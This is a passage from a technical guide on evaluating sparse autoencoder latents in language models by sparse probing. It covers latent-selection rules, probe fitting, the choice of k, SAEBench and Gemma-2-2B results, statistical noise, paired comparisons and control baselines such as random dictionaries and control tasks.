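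| Difference divided by standard deviation | 1.70 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| AUC of the latent alone | 0.925 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Mutual information with the label, in bits | 0.62 | 0.09 | 0.09 |

The *standardised difference* takes almost no extra computation, only a running sum of squares for each latent. But it is still noisy when a class is small. With five positives and 195 negatives, a latent that fires on one positive and no negatives gets 2.8, only slightly less than the 3.3 for a latent that fires on 90% of positives and 5% of negatives, as A does. Dividing by the latent's maximum instead, as *ESSI* does before fitting its probes, gives 0.85 for A and 0.3 for B and C. But a single extreme activation can then make the latent's scaled values small on every other text.

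*Single-latent AUC* uses only the order of the activations, so outliers have little influence. The researcher has to rank latents by how far their AUC is from 0.5, because an AUC near 0 is as informative as one near 1. Calculating the AUC requires sorting only each latent's nonzero activations, and most activations are zero.

*Mutual information* also detects patterns that a linear probe can't use. For example, a latent might be moderately active on positives and either inactive or very active on negatives. A linear probe on this latent alone has a single threshold, so it can't separate the middle of the range from both ends. Mutual information is also slow to estimate for continuous activations. Treating each latent as either on or off makes the estimate fast but discards the strength of the activation.

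None of these scores solves the other two problems. B and C are tied on all three scores, so a probe with k = 3 still includes both. In the exclamation-mark example, E has the same distribution in both classes, so it has an AUC of 0.5 and no mutual information with the label. Selecting E requires a method that considers several latents at once.

### Methods that consider latents together

*L1-regularised regression* fits a logistic probe to all the latents while penalising the sum of the absolute weights, which pushes many weights to zero. The researcher keeps the k latents with the largest absolute weights and usually refits the probe on those alone. This method can find D and E, and it is unlikely to give weight to both B and C. It takes more computation than a mean difference because it involves solving an optimisation problem over all the SAE's latents. The researcher also has to choose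 the strength of the penalty.

L1 is also sensitive to scale. The penalty applies to weights, and a latent that fires at 10 needs only a tenth of the weight to have the same effect as one that fires at 1, so L1 favours latents with larger activations. To correct for this, *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments* (2026) standardises the latents before shortlisting them by absolute mean difference and fitting L1 regressions to the shortlist. Since the weights are biased and change with the number of latents in the regression, it ranks latents by their median position across several fits.

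A variant in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) offers some protection against selecting latents by chance. It uses "knockoffs", synthetic copies of the latents that have similar statistical relations to one another but carry no extra information about the label. A latent is selected only if it contributes more than its copy, and the procedure limits the expected share of false discoveries. The method doubles the number of inputs to the classifier and requires modeling how the latents vary together. The paper's sentiment example covers 512 latents from a model with 70 million parameters. One of the top latents was active on 74% of texts and another on only 5.2%, so latents that fire at very different rates can both be useful. The classifier's 77.4% accuracy was measured on its training data, so it doesn't show how well the selected latents would predict new texts.

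*Exact sparse optimisation* searches for the k latents that jointly give the lowest training loss, and can prove that no other set does better. Gurnee and colleagues used an algorithm that rules out large groups of candidate sets without testing each one, but they still had to restrict it to 50 neurons per probe and stop it after 60 seconds. The guarantee applies only to those 50 neurons and to the algorithm's loss function and regularisation, and doesn't extend to held-out accuracy.

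They also proposed *adaptive thresholding*, a compromise that takes less compute. It fits a regularised probe to many neurons, drops those with the smallest weights, refits on the remainder and repeats, so one run produces probes for a range of k values.

*Cosine similarity with a dense probe* doesn't use the latents' activations at all. The researcher trains a dense probe on the model's activations, which gives a weight vector $w$, and compares it with each latent's encoder direction $e_j$, the latent's row of the encoder matrix:

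$$\cos(e_j, w) = \frac{e_j \cdot w}{\lVert e_j \rVert \, \lVert w \rVert}$$

The selected latent is the one whose direction is closest to the probe's. This requires one dense probe per concept and one dot product per latent, and the lengths of the vectors don't affect the ranking. But the comparison ignores the latent's bias or threshold, so a latent can be well aligned with the probe and still be inactive on most positive texts because its threshold is too high.

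### Comparing the rules on neurons

Gurnee and colleagues compared six ways of selecting neurons, including random choice. These are their held-out F1 scores for four values of k, taken from the best layer for each concept and model and then averaged:

| Rule | k = 1 | k = 3 | k = 5 | k = 8 | Time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random neurons | 0.573 | 0.663 | 0.712 | 0.755 | 0.26 |
| Mean difference | 0.832 | 0.867 | 0.880 | 0.890 | 0.29 |
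| F-statistic | 0.832 | 0.867 | 0.880 | 0.890 | 0.30 |
| Mutual information | 0.831 | 0.863 | 0.876 | 0.886 | 32.2 |
| L1 regression | 0.818 | 0.871 | 0.890 | 0.906 | 7.8 |
| Exact optimisation | 0.831 | 0.876 | 0.891 | 0.902 | 53.0 |

The mean difference did as well as any other rule at k = 1 and took barely longer than choosing at random. The F-statistic compares the variation between the classes with the variation within them. With two classes, it ranks neurons in the same order as the standardised difference, so its result here shows that standardising left the average essentially unchanged.

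From k = 3 onwards, the two methods that consider neurons together did better than those that score them separately. This is consistent with the redundancy problem, which can't arise with a single neuron. The gap is small, though. At k = 8, L1 regression scored 0.016 higher than the mean difference and took about 27 times as long. Exact optimisation scored slightly lower than L1 at k = 8, probably because it often ran out of time.

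Gurnee and colleagues concluded that the mean difference is best when speed matters most, adaptive thresholding when many values of k are needed, and exact optimisation when a formal guarantee is required. Karvonen and colleagues cite this comparison as their reason for using the mean difference in SAEBench.

The comparison offers only limited reassurance about SAEs. Before applying any of the rules, Gurnee and colleagues discarded all but the 1,024 neurons with the largest mean differences in each layer. The layers had between about 2,000 and 16,000 neurons, so in the largest model no rule could select from the bottom 94%. A neuron like latent A, informative but weak, might have been discarded before the other rules could select it, which would hide their advantage. The averages could also hide serious failures on individual concepts. If selecting by mean difference lost 27.5 points, as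 in the invented example, on three concepts out of 100, the average would fall by less than one point. SAE latents are also zero on most inputs and can differ widely in how often they fire, so scale may well matter more for them than for neurons.

### Comparing the rules on SAE latents

Evidence from SAEs is more scattered. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) compared two ways of selecting the latents that best predict a word's first letter. The first was to train an L1-regularised probe on the latents and take the latent with the highest positive weight. The second was to take the latent whose encoder direction had the highest cosine similarity with a dense probe. The mean F1 scores were nearly identical across Gemma Scope SAEs from the first ten layers of Gemma-2-2B, so Chanin and colleagues used cosine similarity, which is simpler and needs less computation.

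The two rules agreed because, for most letters, one or two latents were far more similar to the probe than all the others, and any reasonable rule would probably have found them. This agreement is encouraging for concepts with an obvious latent, but it is little evidence about concepts without one, where the choice of rule is most likely to matter. The comparison also didn't include the mean activation difference.

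*Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability* (2025) compares classifiers that use selected latents with classifiers that use every latent, on two versions of Gemma-2-9B. The selected sets contained the 10, 20 or 50 latents with the largest mean differences, while the full set recorded each latent only as on or off. The full set reached higher peak performance, but the selected sets had a higher F1 and less variation when averaged over the settings. One possible explanation is that a small set leaves out useful information but also gives the classifier fewer chances to overfit. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of selection, because the two approaches also treated the activations differently.

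A rule that finds good predictors may be poor at finding latents that influence the model. *What Remains After Concept Erasure?* (2026) compares five selection rules on an image generator after an attempt to erase the concept "cat" from it. Each rule chose ten latents at each of three places in the model, and the experiment then altered those latents by the same overall amount. Interventions on the latents with the largest absolute mean differences passed a strict test in 2 of 48 trials, compared with 21 for latents taken from SAeUron, an earlier method for removing concepts from image generators. Interventions on random latents never passed. The experiment covers only one concept and one erasure method, and the rules might do better with settings tuned for each. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) compares feature discovery scores with the effects of interventions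 on language models, and attributes one discrepancy in its results to the selection rule rather than to the SAE.

For prediction, a good compromise is to shortlist latents with a fast score and then test each one with a probe. To find the best single latent for each dataset, Kantamneni and colleagues trained a one-latent probe on each of the 128 latents with the largest mean differences and kept the best. In the example with A, B and C, a shortlist of three would be enough to find A. In a real SAE, A could fall outside the top 128 if enough other latents fired strongly, so it is safer to build the shortlist from standardised differences, or from the top latents under both scores. The final choice should use validation data.

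Gao and colleagues fitted a one-latent probe to every latent, which removes the need for a shortlist. Doing this for an SAE with 65,536 latents on the 35 tasks in SAEBench would take about 2.3 million probes. This is feasible because each probe is tiny, but for k = 5 there are far too many possible sets of latents to fit a probe to each one.

Even a better selection method can pick latents that respond to something merely correlated with the concept. For a task about whether a headline appeared during the Obama administration, the best of the 128 latents had an AUC of 0.78 and responded to strings of numbers, often with mathematical notation. Larger sets can also include irrelevant latents. For a task about the phrase "living room", one of the eight latents with the largest mean differences responded to objects and materials used in scientific experiments. Kantamneni and colleagues had a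 language model rank the eight by the relevance of their descriptions. When they tested on sentences translated into French, a probe on the top-ranked latent alone had an AUC 0.024 higher than a probe on all eight. A researcher should therefore read some of the texts that activate a selected latent, including texts from outside the labelled dataset, before naming it after the label.

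## Training the probe, choosing k and reading the score

Once the researcher has selected k latents, only k + 1 numbers remain to be fitted, one weight per latent and a bias. The usual method is logistic regression with a penalty on large weights:

$$\min_{w,\,b}\; -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[y_i \log p_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-p_i)\Big] + c\,R(w), \qquad p_i = \sigma(w \cdot z_i + b)$$

Here $y_i$ is 1 for a positive text and 0 for a negative one, and $z_i$ lists the pooled activations of the k latents on text $i$. The first term is the cross-entropy. The penalty $R(w)$ is the sum of the squared weights (L2) or of their absolute values (L1), and $c$ sets its strength.

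### Penalty, scaling and threshold

Without a penalty on the weights, the fit has no finite solution when the latents separate the classes perfectly, because the cross-entropy keeps falling as the weights grow. The penalty also limits overfitting, but this matters little at small k. With five latents, the probe fits only six numbers, five weights and a bias, to 4,000 texts. Overfitting is much more likely to come from choosing those five latents out of 65,536.

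L1 and L2 penalties differ in how they treat latents that carry the same signal. Suppose two of the k latents are identical and the probe needs a total weight of 2. Under L2, a weight of 1 on each gives a penalty of 1² + 1² = 2, while a weight of 2 on one of them gives 2² = 4, so the fit divides the weight equally. Under L1, the penalty is 2 either way. L1 also pushes weak weights to exactly zero, so a probe with k = 5 may use only three latents. A paper that uses L1 at this stage should report how many weights are nonzero.

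Both penalties favour latents with larger activations, as the L1 regressions used for selection do. The effect is stronger with L2 because it squares the weights. If a rarely active latent needs 100 times the weight of another to have the same influence, its L2 penalty is 10,000 times as large, and the fitted probe will make little use of it, however well it predicts the label. Standardising each latent corrects this, by subtracting its mean on the training texts and dividing by its standard deviation on the same texts.

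The researcher chooses $c$ on validation data. With SAEBench's 4,000 training texts, they could fit the probe on 3,200 and compare values of $c$ on the other 800. They must also select the latents using only the 3,200, for the same reason that they must not use the test texts to select them.

Labeling a text positive when its predicted probability is above 0.5 gives the best accuracy as long as the probabilities are right. They will be wrong if the share of positives changes between training and testing. If half of the training texts but only 20% of the test texts are positive, the probe labels too many test texts positive. Adding ln(0.2/0.8), or about −1.39, to the bias corrects this. The best threshold for F1 is usually below 0.5, and the researcher should set it on the validation data.

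### With one latent, the probe is a cut-off

At k = 1 and a positive weight, the probability exceeds 0.5 exactly when

$$wz + b > 0, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad z > -\frac{b}{w}$$

If the weight $w$ is negative, the probe gives a positive answer when the activation is below the cut-off. For a given sign of $w$, only the ratio of $b$ to $w$ affects the accuracy. The AUC depends only on the order of the texts, so the sign of $w$ is the only part of the fit that affects it.

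Logistic regression may still put the cut-off in the wrong place. If a latent has an activation of 0 on 100 negative texts, 1 on 50 positive texts and 10 on another 50 positive texts, any cut-off between 0 and 1 separates the two classes perfectly. But a very strong penalty forces the probe's weight close to zero, and the fitted cut-off is then roughly the average activation over all the texts, 2.75. The probe misclassifies the 50 positive texts with an activation of 1, and its accuracy drops from 100% to 75%. When k = 1, a researcher can avoid this problem by trying every cut-off on the training texts.

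No cut-off can separate positives on which the latent does not fire from negatives on which it does not fire, because the activation is zero in both cases. If half of the texts are positive and the latent fires on 70% of the positives and none of the negatives, the best possible accuracy is 85%.

The one-latent probes of Gao and colleagues avoid this limit. In their version, the fit itself chooses the latent:

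$$\min_{j,\,w,\,b}\; -\mathbb{E}\Big[y \log \sigma(wz_j + b) + (1-y)\log\big(1-\sigma(wz_j + b)\big)\Big]$$

They solve this for each latent with the Newton–Raphson method, which uses the curvature of the loss to converge in a few steps. Their $z_j$ is the latent's value before the activation function, so it usually differs between two texts even when the latent is inactive on both. A latent can therefore score well because of differences below its activation threshold, which don't affect the SAE's reconstruction. SAEBench's probes use the values after the activation function, so the two tests can give different results for the same SAE.

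### The whole procedure

The steps so far, from labelled texts to a test score, come to about 20 lines:

```
split the labelled texts into train, validation and test,
    keeping passages from one document together

for each text:
    run the model and take each token's activation at the chosen layer
    drop special tokens and apply the SAE encoder to the rest
    z = mean of each latent over the tokens       (or max, or last)

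for each latent j:
    diff[j] = mean of z[j] on train positives
              - mean of z[j] on train negatives

for each k in 1, 2, 5, 16, 128:
    S = the k latents with the largest |diff[j]|
    standardise z[S] with train means and standard deviations
    for each penalty strength c:
        fit w and b on train
        measure accuracy on validation
    keep the w and b with the best validation accuracy
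    measure accuracy once on test

repeat with new random splits, and with retrained SAEs if possible
report the mean, the spread, the share of positives and a dense probe
```

### What each value of k tests

Adding a second latent lets the probe express more kinds of rule. Suppose each latent is either off (0) or on (1) and has a weight of 2. With a bias of −1, the output is positive if at least one latent is on. With a bias of −3, it is positive only if both are. If the weights are instead 2 and −2 and the bias is −1, the output is positive only if the first latent is on and the second is off, so the second can cancel false positives from the first. No choice of weights and bias makes the output positive whenever exactly one latent is on and negative otherwise, because that rule isn't linear.

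| k | What a high accuracy would show |
|---|---|
| 1 | One latent, cut at a single value, predicts the label |
| 2 | A second latent covers cases that the first misses, or cancels its false alarms |
| 5 | A group small enough for a person to inspect latent by latent predicts the label |
| 16 | Many narrow or weak latents add up to the concept |
| 128 | The information is somewhere among the latents that respond most to the label |

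Karvonen and colleagues focus on k = 1 because a single latent per concept is easiest for a person to interpret. They cite evidence that some concepts are spread over several latents, which is a reason to test k = 2 and k = 5 as well.

A probe with k = 128 is barely sparse. In an SAE with an L0 of 160, it can use almost as many latents as are active on a typical token. It can also combine many latents that each correlate only weakly with the concept, like the majority vote among 51 latents in the example about layers. High accuracy at k = 128 is therefore good evidence that the SAE has kept the information, but poor evidence that any single latent represents the concept.

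### Reading accuracy against k

The shape of the curve is more informative than any point on it. These are three invented examples for a balanced task on which a dense probe has an accuracy of 0.96:

| Shape | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 5 | k = 16 | k = 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High start | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Steady climb | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.77 | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| Early plateau | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.84 |

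Researchers hope that the curve of accuracy against k starts high, since this means that the concept is concentrated in one latent. A high start is not evidence of completeness, because the curve would look the same if ten more latents carried the concept equally well.

Accuracy can climb steadily with k for several reasons. The concept may be split across latents for narrower parts. If five latents each fire on a different fifth of the positives and never on a negative, the accuracy is 0.6 at k = 1, 0.7 at k = 2 and 1.0 at k = 5. The label may instead combine several concepts, as "living female soccer players" does in Gurnee and colleagues' example. Or the latents may all be weak correlates, with none for the concept itself. To tell these cases apart, the researcher has to check which texts each latent fires on. Latents for separate parts of a concept fire on separate groups of texts, while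 latents for the ingredients of a combined label fire together on the positives and separately on many of the negatives.

If accuracy stops rising at a small k, well below the dense probe's accuracy, either the SAE has lost some of the information in the model's activation or the selected latents don't include it, perhaps because the selection rule keeps adding near-duplicates. A probe on all the latents can distinguish these explanations. If it matches the dense probe, the SAE has kept the information and the selected latents are missing it.

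Averaging over many tasks can hide differences between them. An average top-1 accuracy of 0.72 could come from 0.72 on every task, or from 0.94 on half of them and 0.50 (chance) on the rest. The first suggests an SAE with mediocre latents for every concept, and the second an SAE with excellent latents for half of the concepts and none for the others. Similarly, average accuracy can rise steadily with k even when accuracy on each task jumps at a different k.

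### Scores of trained autoencoders on Gemma-2-2B

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs with 73,728 latents on two layers of Gemma-2-2B and ran SAEBench's sparse probing test on them. They did this mainly to compare the SAEs with frozen baselines, whose scores turned out to be fairly close, but the results for the ordinary SAEs are useful in themselves. At an L0 of 160, the means and standard deviations over three random seeds were:

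| SAE | Layer | Top-1 accuracy | Top-5 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 12 | 0.721 ± 0.026 | 0.849 ± 0.025 |
| JumpReLU | 12 | 0.704 ± 0.031 | 0.843 ± 0.027 |
| BatchTopK | 19 | 0.806 ± 0.032 | 0.900 ± 0.016 |
| JumpReLU | 19 | 0.813 ± 0.028 | 0.900 ± 0.016 |

At layer 12, a probe on the best single latent in a BatchTopK SAE misclassifies 28% of texts on average across the tasks, compared with 50% for guessing. Using five latents reduces the error to 15%. If each concept had one clean latent, the single-latent error would be much lower.

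Raising k from 1 to 5 removes a similar share of the errors left at k = 1 in both layers, 46% at layer 12 and 48% at layer 19. The score rises less at layer 19 (by 0.094, compared with 0.128 at layer 12) because it starts closer to the ceiling.

Scores are clearly higher at layer 19, by 0.085 at k = 1 for BatchTopK. Karvonen and colleagues also found that sparse probing scores for Gemma Scope's SAEs rose in later layers of both the 2-billion and the 9-billion parameter model. Later layers may represent properties of a text, such as its topic, more explicitly. The scores can't show whether the SAEs at layer 19 are better or the concepts are easier to find there.

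Single latents might do better on programming language than on sentiment, because code has characteristic tokens on nearly every line, whereas the opinion in a review may depend on a few words. This is a guess, since the SAEBench paper gives averages over all 35 tasks rather than separate scores for these two. A researcher who compares them should also consider the dense probe's accuracy on each task. Suppose that top-1 accuracy is 0.80 for sentiment and 0.85 for Python, and that dense probes reach 0.90 and 0.99. Python has the higher score, but its latent covers only 71% of the distance from guessing (0.50) to the dense probe, while the sentiment latent covers 75%. With 1,000 test texts per task, a difference of less than about 0.035 between two such accuracies could easily be due to the sample of texts.

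### What SAEBench found

Karvonen and colleagues report that sparse probing did little to distinguish their SAEs, because the scores fell within a narrow range across types, widths and values of L0. But all the SAEs scored higher than probes on single residual-stream coordinates, which reached 0.65 at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B.

The scores probably fall in a narrow range because sparse probing isn't sensitive to the ways in which the SAEs differ, rather than because the SAEs are equally good. When the same SAEs on the same layer are tested on feature absorption and the removal of spurious correlations, Matryoshka SAEs beat the other types by 30–40%. Sparse probing can miss serious flaws in a latent. For example, a latent that doesn't activate on 5% of the cases it should cover could mislead someone trying to understand it, but the gap lowers a top-1 probe's accuracy by at most 2.5 points on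 a balanced task.

The rankings within the narrow range also cast doubt on high top-1 accuracy as evidence of disentanglement. Matryoshka SAEs scored best in the usual L0 range of 40 to 200, but the highest top-1 scores came from ReLU SAEs with 65,000 latents and an L0 above 200. ReLU SAEs were the worst at preserving the model's predictions, and every other type beat them on absorption and on three tests of disentanglement.

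Karvonen and colleagues don't explain the result. One possibility is that at a high L0 each latent fires on more tokens, so its average over a text is less often zero and the probe misses fewer positives. Gao and colleagues' results partly fit this explanation, since probe scores on GPT-2 small first improved and then worsened as L0 rose. However, their TopK SAEs generally did better than their ReLU SAEs, the reverse of SAEBench's result. Gao and colleagues used a different model and different tasks, and scored the latents by cross-entropy, using their values before the activation function. Any of these differences could account for the disagreement, so anyone claiming that one type of SAE is better at sparse probing should state which test they used.

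SAEBench also compares SAEs with principal components, which are perpendicular directions ordered by how much the activations vary along them. Karvonen and colleagues computed the components from 200 million activations and treated each as a latent. The SAEs' lead over the components grew substantially from k = 1 to k = 5. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that SAEs may be particularly good at capturing concepts that need several latents.

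The SAE latents' growing lead over principal components may have explanations less favourable to SAEs. Gemma-2-2B has only 2,304 principal components, so a probe on an SAE with 65,000 latents has about 28 times as many candidates to choose from. Selecting by mean activation difference also favours variables with a large scale, and the leading components have by far the largest. It may therefore pick five high-variance components when lower-variance ones would predict the label better. Repeating the comparison with standardised differences would show how much of the growing lead is due to the selection rule.

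The results for Pythia-160M followed a substantially different pattern. Karvonen and colleagues attribute this to the smaller model's weaker representation of the concepts, so they base their main comparisons on Gemma-2-2B.

### How much of a difference is noise

Gao and colleagues called their probe metric "quite noisy" even though it covers 61 tasks, and Karvonen and colleagues quote the remark alongside their own results. Some of the noise comes from the test itself, so Chanin treats a difference at k = 1 as reliable only if it exceeds about 0.035.

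Training the SAE again with another seed also changes the score. In Korznikov and colleagues' results, the standard deviation of top-1 accuracy over three seeds is about 0.03, while the gap between BatchTopK and JumpReLU is 0.017 at layer 12 and 0.007 at layer 19. The gaps even have opposite signs. The standard error of the difference between two means of three runs is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.026^2}{3} + \frac{0.031^2}{3}} \approx 0.023$$

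at layer 12, which is larger than the gap. For a gap of 0.017 to be twice its standard error, each type would need about 25 seeds. Korznikov and colleagues report a training time of about 12 hours per SAE on one A100 graphics card, so the comparison would take some 600 hours. The difference between the layers, by contrast, is more than three times its standard error and is probably real.

Even the figure of 0.03 is uncertain, because three runs are too few to estimate a spread precisely. If the scores are normally distributed, a standard deviation of 0.026 measured on three runs is compatible with a true value from 0.014 to 0.16.

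Differences in reconstruction quality between runs don't seem to explain the noise. The BatchTopK SAEs at layer 12 explained a 0.852 share of the variance, with a standard deviation of only 0.001. Evidently, SAEs can reconstruct activations equally well using latents that differ in how well they match human labels.

Training many seeds takes a lot of compute, so benchmarks often rely on other patterns in the results. Karvonen and colleagues trained SAEs of each type and width at six target values of L0, and they advise comparing types at several values, which also guards against noise. If two types were equally good and the six comparisons were independent, a given type would have a 1 in 64 chance of winning all six. A win at a single L0 is much weaker evidence. For example, one BatchTopK run by Korznikov and colleagues at an L0 of 225 scored 0.70 at layer 12, compared with an average of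 0.721 at an L0 of 160, but this difference is not enough to conclude that the lower L0 is better.

A cheaper way to reduce noise is to make the comparison paired, so that both SAEs face the same conditions. For two scores $A$ and $B$ with the same standard deviation $s$ and a correlation of $r$, the standard deviation of their difference is

$$s\sqrt{2(1-r)}$$

If each SAE's score has a standard deviation of $s = 0.03$, the difference between two SAEs' scores has a standard deviation of 0.042 when the scores are independent, but 0.013 when their correlation is 0.9. Using the same texts, splits and probe seeds for both SAEs raises the correlation, because a hard sample then lowers both scores. Training both SAEs from the same starting point, on the same data in the same order, may raise it further.

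### A paired comparison in detail

Deshpande (2026), in *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders*, makes such a comparison to test a new training objective. The idea behind the objective is that two reconstructions can have the same squared error but preserve different information. Deshpande measures the difference with ridge regression, which is linear regression with an L2 penalty. If each row of $X$ is one of $n$ activations, $\rho$ is the strength of the penalty and $y$ is any list of $n$ target values, the best ridge probe's predictions are

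$$K_X\,y, \qquad K_X = X\,(X^\top X + n\rho I)^{-1} X^\top$$

Replacing $X$ with the SAE's reconstruction $\hat{X}$ gives the predictions of a probe refitted on the reconstruction. The new objective adds to the usual loss the squared distance between the two sets of predictions, $\lVert K_X y - K_{\hat{X}}\,y \rVert^2$, relative to the size of the original predictions and averaged over random targets, so it needs no labels. In three pairs of SAEs trained on GPT-2 small, each pair sharing its starting point and data order, the new objective reduced this distance by 10.6–11.4% without increasing the reconstruction error.

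An SAE that preserves more of what linear probes can read might do better at sparse probing. To test this, Deshpande compared two BatchTopK SAEs trained on layer 8 of Pythia-160M, one with the ordinary objective and one with the new one. They were matched in size (16,384 latents) and target sparsity (an L0 of 32), and their reconstruction errors differed by only 0.3%.

Deshpande's test covered 113 labelled tasks, grouped into 60 families of related concepts. Deshpande trained L1-penalised probes with k = 1, 2 and 5 on every task, using ten probe seeds. The main measure, fixed in advance, was the difference in AUC at k = 5, which guards against reporting whichever k looks best. The analysis would stop with an error if any combination of task, k, seed and SAE was missing, so a failed run on a hard task could not raise one side's average unnoticed.

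Deshpande averaged the results first over the seeds within a task, then over the tasks in a family, and finally over the families. Results on related tasks tend to rise and fall together, so counting each task as separate evidence would make the overall result look more certain than it is. For the same reason, Deshpande calculated the confidence interval by resampling whole families 10,000 times. The problem is worse for SAEBench, whose 35 tasks come from only five datasets, too few to resample usefully.

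The new SAE's AUC at k = 5 was lower by 0.0039 on average, with a 95% interval from 0.0012 to 0.0069. It was lower for all ten probe seeds, by 0.0009 to 0.0066. An unpaired comparison could not have detected a difference this small, given the noise described above. The new SAE still did better on 29 of the 60 families, so the average doesn't mean that it was worse by a similar amount on most concepts.

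Deshpande also fitted L2-penalised probes to the original activations, to each SAE's full reconstruction and to all of its latents together. The two SAEs scored nearly the same on both their reconstructions and their full sets of latents. The new SAE's small deficit at k = 5 therefore comes from how it distributes information among its latents, not from a loss of information. The same check distinguishes the two explanations of an early plateau.

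However, the ten seeds vary only the probe, and the result rests on one pair of trained SAEs. The interval accounts for the choice of concept families but not for randomness in SAE training, so another pair trained from a different starting point could show a difference of the opposite sign. Deshpande therefore treats the result as conditional on this pair, and trained no more pairs because the main measure had not improved. The result is enough to reject the idea that preserving linear probes automatically concentrates concepts in fewer latents, but not to show that the new objective makes sparse probing worse in general.

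## Comparing the score with random dictionaries and other controls

Korznikov and colleagues' BatchTopK SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B have a top-1 accuracy of 0.72, well above the 0.5 expected from guessing. But that score could come from a mistake in the procedure, from single words in the texts, or from any large collection of directions, learned or not. Researchers check these explanations with controls, which repeat the test after removing or randomising one possible source of the score. If the score hardly changes, that source wasn't responsible for it.

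| Control | What the researcher changes | Explanation ruled out if the control scores clearly lower |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | Gives each text the label of another text at random | The procedure finds patterns in noise |
| Control task | Gives each word a fixed random label | The probe memorised a label for each word |
| Single coordinates | Probes the raw coordinates of the activation | One coordinate already tracked the concept as well |
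| Principal components | Probes the directions of greatest variance | A standard choice of directions does as well |
| Bag-of-words classifier | Probes word counts, with no language model | The words alone, in any order, give away the label |
| SAE on an untrained model | Gives the language model random weights | The model didn't need to learn anything |
| Frozen baseline | Fixes part of the SAE at or near random values | That part of the SAE didn't need training |

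A bag-of-words classifier should have the same limit on its number of features as the probe it is compared with. Top-1 accuracy should be compared with the accuracy of the best single word, and a dense probe with a classifier that uses all the words. If the rule "contains the word *guitar*" finds reviews of musical instruments as accurately as the best latent does, the latent's score is not evidence that it represents more than a word. The score doesn't prove that the latent is a word detector either, since a latent for music in general could have the same score.

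### Lucky samples and lucky directions

Korznikov and colleagues suggest that an SAE's size alone can inflate its sparse probing score, because with tens of thousands of latents "some will inevitably correlate with concept clusters by chance". "By chance" could mean two things. A latent may have nothing to do with the concept but happen to separate the texts that the researcher collected (a *lucky sample*). Or its direction may be random but still correlate with the concept, on new texts as well as the collected ones (a *lucky direction*).

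A rough calculation shows how far a lucky sample can go. Suppose that all 65,536 latents in an SAE are independent Gaussian noise, unrelated to the label. The largest absolute mean activation difference among them will be about 4.5 standard errors. With $n$ texts, half of them positive, one standard error is $2/\sqrt{n}$ of a latent's standard deviation, so

$$\text{largest difference} \approx 4.5 \cdot \frac{2}{\sqrt{n}} \ \text{standard deviations}$$

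A cut-off halfway between the two class means then gives these accuracies:

| Texts used for selection | Largest difference, in standard deviations | Accuracy on the same texts | Accuracy on new texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 0.14 | 53% | 50% |
| 400 | 0.45 | 59% | 50% |
| 40 | 1.4 | 76% | 50% |

Real latents are neither independent nor Gaussian, so these figures are approximate. Overlap between latents makes the largest difference smaller, while latents that fire rarely but strongly can make it larger, especially in small samples.

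A researcher can test for this kind of luck by shuffling the labels and repeating the whole procedure, including the selection of latents. Accuracy on the test texts should then be close to 50%. A higher figure suggests that the selection used the test texts. With 4,000 texts, this mistake would add only about three points, so the researcher could easily miss it with one shuffled run on one task. With 40 texts, it could add 26 points.

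The random directions in the frozen baselines must correlate with the concepts, because lucky samples can't explain their scores. SAEBench measures accuracy on separate test texts, where a noise latent would be right half of the time. Under the same Gaussian assumptions, a latent with an accuracy of 0.64 has a mean difference of about 0.7 standard deviations, which is five times the largest difference that noise would produce in 4,000 texts.

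Random directions can classify better than chance because they are almost never exactly perpendicular to the direction that separates two classes. In Gemma-2-2B's 2,304 dimensions, the cosine similarity between two random directions is typically around 1/√2304, or 0.02. Among 73,728 random directions, the best match to a given concept has a similarity of about 4.5 times that, or 0.09. If the activations varied equally in all directions and a dense probe were 96% accurate, this best match would be about 57% accurate. Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, which effectively reduces the number of dimensions. With 500 dimensions, the same calculation gives 64%.

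Increasing the number of candidate latents from 2,304 to 73,728 raises the best similarity by only about a fifth, and the accuracy in the 2,304-dimensional example by about one point. The number of latents alone is therefore unlikely to explain much of the score. The structure of the activations is probably more important, because it lets many different directions pick up broad properties such as language or topic.

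### Control tasks

Shuffled labels can't show whether a probe memorises, because nothing it memorises about them would help on the test texts. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed random labels that carry over to the test texts. For part-of-speech tagging, they gave each word in the vocabulary one of 45 tags at random and used that tag wherever the word occurred. "Dog", for example, might be tagged as an adverb in every sentence. A probe can learn these tags only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. They define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

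They tested probes on the first layer of ELMo, an earlier language model:

| Probe | Real tags | Control tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large nonlinear probe is as accurate as the linear one on the real tags, but it could have achieved this largely by memorising words. Selectivity can also change a comparison between layers. A linear probe on ELMo's second layer was slightly less accurate than one on the first, at 96.6%, but its selectivity was higher, at 31.4. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer's probe may be slightly more accurate because word identity is easier to read from that layer.

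*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticises this design because "love" always has the same tag in the control task, while in real English it can be a noun or a verb. The best possible model for the control task therefore only memorises each word's tag, and the task may be rather trivial and unlike language. So control accuracy indicates how easily a probe can memorise words from a given representation, not how hard the real task is.

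A sparse probe with k = 1 is too simple to memorise a vocabulary. It is more likely to fail by selecting a latent for something that merely correlates with the concept. A useful control task for sparse probes should therefore label examples by the suspected correlate.

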